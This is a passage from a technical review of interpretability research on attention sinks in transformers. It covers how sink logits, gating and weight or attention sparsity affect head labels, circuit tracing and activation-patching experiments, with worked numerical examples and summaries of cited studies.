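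The importance score is an imperfect guide to function. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, it is one minus first-token attention, the measure that missed about half of the removable heads in Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' test of that model. In gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next, the gate multiplies the head's output, but a head with an open gate can still have a small output because its value vectors are short. Like the sink score, the importance score is an average, so it hides how a head's activity varies from token to token. The paper's appendix describes Qwen3-Next's gates as per-channel, so the score for that model also averages over channels that may behave quite differently.

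When a head has several sinks, no single gate describes its activity. Suppose an output gate is 0.6 and a token with a near-zero value vector receives 80 percent of the attention. The head's effective gate is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12, but the importance score is still 0.6. The paper acknowledges this problem for all three designs and proposes subtracting every sink's weight, but that requires finding all the sinks. Punctuation marks can attract a lot of attention and also carry information about the text before them, so treating them all as sinks would make some active heads look idle.

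Uneven use of heads doesn't seem to be necessary for good performance. With a training penalty on the imbalance, the average benchmark score of the paper's 2-billion-parameter models rose from 45.46 to 46.83 percent for the ordinary model and from 46.30 to 47.70 percent for the gated one. The sink-logit model gained only 0.15 points. Which heads were most active also varied more between datasets with the penalty, so labels from a single dataset would be even less reliable. The penalty acts on gates, not outputs, so a head could satisfy it by opening its gate while still adding very little.

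### Selective patterns and causal roles

A head can be active and have a clear pattern without helping the model do the task. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu tested this on four tasks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. In one task, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to" and has to continue with "Mary". Xu selected heads by four patterns from earlier work on GPT-2 small: previous-token heads, induction heads, "name-mover" heads that attend to the correct name, and "S-inhibition" heads that attend to the repeated one. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, after Xu replaced the selected heads' outputs with their average.

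| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Each model depended most on a different kind of head. Pythia's strongest name-mover attended about 20 times as much to the correct name as to the repeated one, a higher ratio than any head had in the other two models. Yet removing Pythia's top five name-movers improved its accuracy. They may still serve as a backup, because removing them along with the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points, compared with 33 for removing the S-inhibition heads alone.

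As a control, Xu removed ten random sets of heads from the same layers. In OLMoE, this lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on average, so the 18-point loss is specific to the name-movers. The control was much less clear for some other tasks, because removing almost any five heads from the first layer did serious damage.

Sink heads caused a more specific problem in a task where the model reads which city each of two people lives in and must recall one person's city. Xu picked the five heads in Pythia 1B that attended most selectively to the correct city. Removing them raised accuracy from 49.0 to 86.4 percent. Four of the five were labeled as sink heads and attended to the city only as a secondary target. When Xu excluded sink heads and chose the next best five, removing those lowered accuracy to 32.8 percent, as one would expect if they helped the model recall the city.

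The same filter failed in OLMo 1B. Its top five heads were all labeled sinks, but three helped with the task, since removing any one of them lowered accuracy by 6 to 17 points. Removing the five heads that passed the filter changed accuracy by only 0.8 points. Discarding sink heads can therefore remove a source of confusion in one model but the relevant heads in another. Xu recommends testing each head individually, although the problem with backups described above still applies.

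The measured effect of removing heads also depends on the metric. In OLMo 1B, removing the heads selected for comparing two years changed accuracy by only 0.6 points but clearly reduced the model's preference for correct years over incorrect ones.

Pattern labels predict a head's function better when the task is little more than the pattern itself. In all three models, removing the three or four heads with the highest induction selectivity eliminated almost all correct answers on the artificial induction test, although the models had got only 1 to 5 percent right before the removal.

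### Matched models with and without sinks

No study appears to have applied the same full set of functional labels to matched models with and without sinks. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion came closest in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026). They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of random tokens that ended with a pair the model could complete by induction. They called a second-layer head a sink head if it gave the first token over 90 percent of its attention at the random positions, where there was nothing to copy.

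Varre and colleagues repeated this with softmax and five other attention functions, with and without dividing each row of weights by its total. Sink heads were more common when the weights were positive and each row had to sum to one. The heads they call sinks are thus often inactive induction heads, and whether they count as sinks depends partly on the attention function.

They also compared two 7-billion-parameter language models, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid, trained with the same settings and compute. For each head, they measured the average share of a row's total attention that went to its most-attended token. The shares were clearly higher with softmax. This doesn't show that the softmax heads were more specialised, because the measure doesn't distinguish a sink from a useful match. It also gives a sigmoid row with almost no total attention the same weight as a fully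 active one.

Focused attention may not reflect a head's function. In a simplified model of one head, Varre and colleagues prove that training the scores and value vectors together can push all the softmax weight onto one position, even if spreading it out would work equally well. They also trained a classifier on sequences in which every token revealed the answer, so any attention pattern could solve the task. With one softmax head, changing a single token often flipped the prediction, which suggests that the head relied on very few tokens. If ordinary softmax training produces such patterns when the task doesn't require them, a redesigned model could have fewer sharply focused heads and still perform the same functions. Testing whether a redesigned model has lost functions or only focused attention would require matched models, gate-weighted labels and experiments that remove the labelled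 heads from both models.

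## Tracing circuits

A label such as "induction head" describes where a head attends, and circuit analysis tries to explain why by tracing a behaviour through a small set of components and connections. In an ordinary softmax model, an analyst also has to explain why a head attends to content on one input and to the sink on another, and a full explanation includes the parts of the model that create the sink.

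### Why a head leaves the sink

Whether a head attends to a content token c or to BOS depends on the difference between their scores:

log(weight(i, c) / weight(i, BOS)) = score(i, c) − score(i, BOS)

In the running example, "cat" has a weight of 0.06 and BOS has 0.90, so the score of "cat" is about 2.7 lower. Looking only at what raises the score of "cat" can mislead, because the same part of the query may also raise the score of BOS. If part of the query adds 3 to the score of "cat" alone, the weight of "cat" rises from 0.06 to 0.56, but if it adds 3 to both scores, the ratio of the two weights stays the same.

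Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked out where the first token gets its advantage in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Each GPT-2 head adds a learned vector, the query bias β, to every query. With q(i) as the rest of the query and k(j) as the key, and leaving out the usual scaling,

score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) + β · k(j) + terms that are the same for every j

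The last terms do not affect the softmax. The middle term, β · k(j), depends on the attended token but not on the attending one, and in layers 4 to 11 it was much larger for the first token than for the others. It therefore raises the first token's score relative to the others in every row, and a content token can outscore the first token only by matching the query well.

GPT-2 builds this advantage from the position vector it adds to each token's embedding at the input. The first layer's MLP (its feed-forward part) turns the vector for position 1 into one with three enormous coordinates. The key matrices of later heads then map those coordinates to a direction close to the query bias. To test this, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one part of the model at a time, using 300 short texts of ordinary language, maths and code.

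| Change | Attention to the first token (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3 |
| Remove the query biases | 25.1 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 1.7 |
| Swap the MLP's versions of the first two position vectors | 3.5 |
| Swap the original position vectors at the same point | 55.7 |
| Remove the first token's word embedding | 56.1 |
| Zero the key weights for the three large coordinates | 36.7 |
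| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 56.3 |

The sink depends on position, not on which word comes first. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that the three parts don't fully explain the sink, since removing the query biases left almost half of it.

An analyst can't apply this explanation to other models. Many have no query biases but still form sinks, and other researchers have found sinks in models without MLPs or without position encodings. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the sink in Llama models to the fact that the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector. At every other position, the output averages several vectors, which makes it shorter and less consistent from text to text. Within the first two layers, the MLPs turn this difference into a very long vector that points in nearly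 the same direction for every text.

Peng and colleagues estimate the effect of averaging with a simple model. If all value vectors have length one and a cosine of α with a common direction, the expected squared length of the output is

α² + (1 − α²) × Σⱼ weight(i, j)²

A head's squared attention weights sum to 1 at the first token and to less wherever the head spreads its attention. In Llama 3.1 8B without BOS, the first layer's attention output had an average length of 0.87 at the first token, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 much later in the text. The drop from the first token to the second is small, so length alone would be a weak signal. The consistent direction probably matters too.

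*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that the length of the first token's vector in Llama-2-7B jumps at the layer where the sink appears, and called the long vector a critical precursor. But according to Peng and colleagues, the same study found that lengthening another token's vector did not turn it into a sink, while increasing the variance of its attention output did. A long vector may therefore be part of how the sink works but not enough to create one.

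With a sink logit b, the comparison becomes score(i, c) − b. The analyst can read b from the model's parameters and does not need to trace how the model builds a sink, unless the head also uses the first token as one.

### Query-key attribution

Because an attention score is a dot product, if the query and key are each a sum of feature vectors (such as one for "this token is a verb"), the score is a sum over all pairs of a query feature and a key feature. Kamath and colleagues (2025) used query-key interactions of this kind to explain attention patterns. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) write that this work made progress, but that the resulting attention circuits are usually not simple because a single function tends to be spread over many heads.

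To explain why a head attended to "cat" and not to BOS, the analyst should break the difference between their scores into contributions from feature pairs. This difference is the query's dot product with k(cat) − k(BOS). A breakdown of the "cat" score alone would include the pair from the earlier example that added 3 to both scores and so did not move attention from BOS to "cat".

The same split applies in reverse to an idle head. The BOS key is almost constant across texts, so its score depends almost entirely on the query. In GPT-2, part of that score comes from the query bias and is the same for every attending token. The analyst can report that part as a fixed threshold and focus on the query features that raise or lower the rest. With a sink logit, the whole threshold is fixed, so a feature pair that changes the score of "cat" changes the gap between "cat" and the sink by the same amount.

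### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made circuits easier to trace by training transformers with most of their weights forced to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The models are small, resemble GPT-2 and are trained on Python code.

Gao and colleagues find a circuit by learning a mask that removes as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss on a task below a target. A node is a neuron or a single channel of the residual stream, a query, a key or a value, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The method freezes removed nodes at their average activation. Across 20 simple coding tasks, circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss, a difference the researchers attribute to weight sparsity.

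*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* adds a learned sink logit to each head in some of its models, and reports in an appendix that this "leads to cleaner attention circuits" without much effect on loss. The figure it cites plots loss against learning rate for models of three widths, with and without the sink logit. This supports the claim that the sink logit has little effect on loss, but the figure doesn't measure the size or cleanliness of any circuit.

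The claim is plausible, though, partly because of how the paper measures circuit size. Its definitions seem to exclude sink logits from both nodes and edges, so a circuit can use one without getting larger. A model without sink logits might need several nodes to build a sink at the first token, and all of them would count. Some of the improvement could therefore come from moving part of the computation into sink logits, where it isn't counted. Even so, one stored number is easier to understand than a chain of neurons that serves the same purpose.

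### The sink as a threshold

In one circuit that Gao and colleagues describe, the sink logit is part of the algorithm. The task is to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and with two if it is nested. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a value channel in a head in layer 2. This head's query is close to zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to every token and outputs the channel's average over the text. The average rises with the number of opening brackets and serves as a measure of nesting depth.

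A second head, in layer 4, uses this measure as its query. Its scores stay far below the sink logit in a flat list, and the head outputs almost nothing. In a nested list, the scores rise far above it, and the head raises the probability of two closing brackets.

Suppose the second head's score is 200 times the average and the same for every attended token, and b is 18. In a 20-token text, a flat list with one opening bracket gives an average of 0.05 and a score of 10, while a nested list with two gives an average of 0.10 and a score of 20. The gate, sigmoid(LSE − b), is then 0.007 for the flat list and 0.993 for the nested one. Ordinary softmax with no sink would give the same weights in both cases, because it has no fixed sink logit to compare the scores with. In an ordinary model, BOS could serve as the reference, but only if its key responded differently to the depth signal, and the analyst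 would have to explain that too.

The circuit also predicts mistakes. If the nested list in the example grows to 40 tokens without more opening brackets, the average falls to 0.05 and the gate to about 0.01, so the head treats the list as flat. Gao and colleagues found this failure on long lists in the full, unpruned model. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. Long lists caused the same failure in dense models of similar ability. This suggests that those models also average over the text, though they may not use a sink as the threshold.

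The main account covers six channels, which have 283 edges to the rest of the model. It omits another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 more.

The neatest circuit in the paper comes from a model without sink logits. The circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The first MLP computes two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. The last token always has the same positive query, so it attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

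This head doesn't need a sink on this task because every prompt contains an opening mark it can attend to. It only has to select a token, whereas the layer 4 head in the bracket circuit has to be active on some prompts and inactive on others. The two circuits come from different models and tasks, so comparing their sizes can't show the effect of a sink logit. But they do suggest that an explicit sink helps most with heads whose function depends on how active they are.

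### Doubts about the pruned circuits

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on most tasks. But the pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a boy with "is" and one about a girl with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The model never learned the nonsense task, so the pruning method may be building circuits as well as finding them.

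In another of Drori's examples, one head in the full model attended strongly from the last token to the person's name. The pruned circuit kept none of this head's query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. It still worked because the remaining value nodes were active only on names. The circuit was small and easy to read, but it misrepresented how the head found the name in the full model.

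Pruned circuits also behaved differently from the full model on new prompts. Drori pruned a model on sentences with one male and one female name, then tested the resulting circuits on sentences where both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81 percent of these sentences. Many of the circuits were almost always wrong, because they had learned to pick the gender opposite to the second name's.

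Drori blames the pruning method, not weight sparsity. Drori also mostly set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages, which may be more faithful. There is also evidence for the bracket circuit that doesn't depend on pruning. Its first head attends equally to every token, like the head in Drori's example, but the full model failed on long lists, as we would expect if the head really averages across tokens.

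Individual weights also appear easier to interpret in sparse models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero, had a language model write a rule for when that weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. The rules held up for about 15 percent of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model, but for only 0.4 percent in Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model. In Drori's models, the figures were 9.6 percent for the sparse one and 1.5 percent for the dense one. The study covers only MLP weights, so it doesn't show whether sparsity makes attention easier to interpret.

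### Making attention sparse after training

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start from an existing model and make only its attention sparse. They multiply each softmax weight by a gate that is either 0 or 1:

weight(i, j) = gate(i, j) × softmax weight(i, j)

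During training, the gate is 1 with probability sigmoid(q(i) · k(j)). Training minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the model's loss at a target close to the original. The method doesn't rescale the remaining weights, so a row can sum to anything from zero to one.

In GPT-2, only 0.22 percent of the attention weights stayed above zero, or fewer than ten per head on a 64-token text, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, 0.44 percent stayed above zero, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

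Draye and colleagues used activation patching to look for circuits. This method replaces a component's activation with its value from a corrupted prompt that leads to a different answer. They ranked attention heads by how much patching them changed the model's preference for the right answer. Then they counted how many of the highest-ranked heads they had to keep, with the others frozen, to preserve 90 percent of that preference. When the task was to continue copying a string of letters, this took 61 heads in ordinary GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse version. The nine had clear induction patterns, with each token attending to a single earlier one. On other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer individual attention weights.

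The sink mostly disappeared as well. In ordinary GPT-2, attention to BOS rose after the early layers and stayed high. In the sparse version, it was concentrated in the first three layers and was about zero from layer 5 onward (counting from 0). The training allows heads to stay idle without a sink, and it discourages sinks because it penalizes an open gate to BOS as much as any other open gate.

However, BOS can still affect the head when its gate is closed, because the softmax runs over all the tokens before the gates apply. If BOS takes 90 percent of the softmax weight in the running example and its gate is closed, the map shows 0.02 for "The", 0.06 for "cat" and 0.02 for "sat", as it would with a sink logit. BOS scales the head down even though its column is blank. To rule this out, an analyst would have to check the softmax weights before the gates apply.

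The sparse circuits are also only a partial guide to the original model. On two tasks in GPT-2, about 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads were the same in both versions. The overlap in single attention weights was 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly paired heads. Draye and colleagues say they meant to reorganise the computation, not to preserve it. Someone who wants to understand the original GPT-2 would learn more by applying value-based measures to it.

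A second analysis traced connections between features using cross-layer transcoders, which approximate a model's MLPs with more interpretable features. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80 percent of the link between "large" and the answer "small" in the sparse model, while the ordinary model took more than forty heads to reach the same share. All five heads in the sparse model read from the word "large" and wrote directly to the last token.

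That simplicity may come from the tool. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that cross-layer transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same output. The link from "large" to "small" is a single-step explanation, so it may leave out intermediate steps. Comparing the two models is safer because both were traced with the same method, but the transcoders might fit one model more faithfully than the other.

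### Sparsity or the missing sink

Draye and colleagues removed most of the sink and almost all of the other attention weights at once, so their results can't separate the two effects. Sparsity probably accounts for most of the combined effect, judging by the number of weights involved. On a text of 64 tokens, a head has 2,080 possible attention weights, of which 64 go to the first token. Removing only those would leave 97 percent of the weights. The weights on the first token may also add little to a patching score, because that token is often the same in the original and corrupted prompts and so has the same value vector.

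Removing the sink could still help circuit tracing indirectly. If the geometric account in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* is right, a head without a sink has more freedom to separate relevant tokens from irrelevant ones, so one head might do what previously took several.

Sparsity can make circuits smaller without removing the attention sink. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replace a weight matrix in an ordinary pretrained model with the product of two sparse matrices. They leave the softmax unchanged, so unused attention still has to go somewhere. In GPT-2 and several Qwen models, circuits built from these sparse matrices needed fewer connections than circuits from competing methods to reproduce a behaviour equally well. Splitting a matrix exactly into two dense ones did not give the same benefit,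 which suggests that sparsity is the cause. Most of these tests changed a single MLP matrix, but one replaced every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2.

In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao gives a simple reason to expect this. If most weights are zero, most of the connections a circuit could use don't exist. A sink logit doesn't remove any connections between neurons, and at most makes some of them unnecessary.

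No published experiment appears to isolate the sink's effect on circuit size. One could train weight-sparse models with and without sink logits, prune them to the same task loss, and count the nodes and edges in each circuit, including any that create a sink at the first token. For sparse post-training, one could exempt attention to BOS from the sparsity penalty as a control. If the sink survived and the circuits were still as small, sparsity alone would explain their size.

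### How patching goes wrong

Researchers often test a connection by hiding one token from a head. If they do this before the softmax, the softmax redistributes the hidden token's weight among the other tokens, and in an idle head nearly all of it goes to the sink. Hiding "cat" this way in the running example raises the weight of BOS from 0.90 to about 0.96 and changes the output to (−0.074, 0.021). Removing only the contribution of "cat" after the softmax gives (−0.07, 0.02), so the two methods produce nearly the same output in this example.

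The extra attention that the sink receives when another token is hidden matters if the sink has a long value vector. If BOS has the value (−5, 0), hiding "cat" before the softmax changes the first coordinate of the output by about −0.35, almost six times what "cat" had contributed. An analyst could mistake the effect of the extra attention to BOS for an effect of "cat".

Active heads have the opposite problem. Suppose the weights are 0.10 for BOS, 0.80 for "cat" and 0.05 each for "The" and "sat", with the original value vectors. Hiding "cat" raises the weights of the other two words to 0.25 each, and the output falls from (0.84, 0.85) to (0.2, 0.25). Without this redistribution it would have fallen to (0.04, 0.05), so the test understates how much the head relied on "cat". A sink logit doesn't prevent the redistribution, although the part that goes to the sink adds nothing to the output.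 Setting the token's contribution to zero after the softmax avoids the problem in any model, but it doesn't show what the head would do if the token were absent.

Removing whole components can destroy the sink. Skipping all the MLPs in GPT-2 halved the attention to the first token, and many heads that should have been idle presumably became active. An MLP that helps build the sink could therefore look essential to every task. Patching from a corrupted prompt can instead hide the components that build the sink. If both prompts start with the same token, these components have the same activations in both, so they never appear in the circuit, even though the circuit depends on them.

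Replacing activations with averages usually does less damage than setting them to zero, but the average has to be computed separately for each position. An average over all positions would overwrite the first token's unusual vector with a typical one and could remove the sink. Replacing activations does not overwrite a sink logit, because the logit is a parameter.

The effect of removing BOS from the input varies widely between models. Peng and colleagues counted heads with a first-token sink, using the usual threshold of 0.3. Without BOS, the share in Llama 3.1 8B barely changed from the third layer onward (95.39 to 95.35 percent), because the next token became the sink. In Mistral-7B, the share across all layers fell from 87.45 to 1.87 percent, and the model's loss fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. They counted only sinks at the first position, so Mistral may have used other tokens as sinks.

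Patching can create a sink. Some experiments block a token from attending to earlier tokens to test whether it receives information from them. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Peng et al.) reports that this change alone turned the token into a sink, because its attention output, like the first token's, was then not mixed with values from other tokens. Later heads may then attend to the token because of the intervention rather than its content. Recording each head's sink mass before and after a patch, at every position that could act as a sink, shows whether the experiment changed more than the connection it was meant to test.
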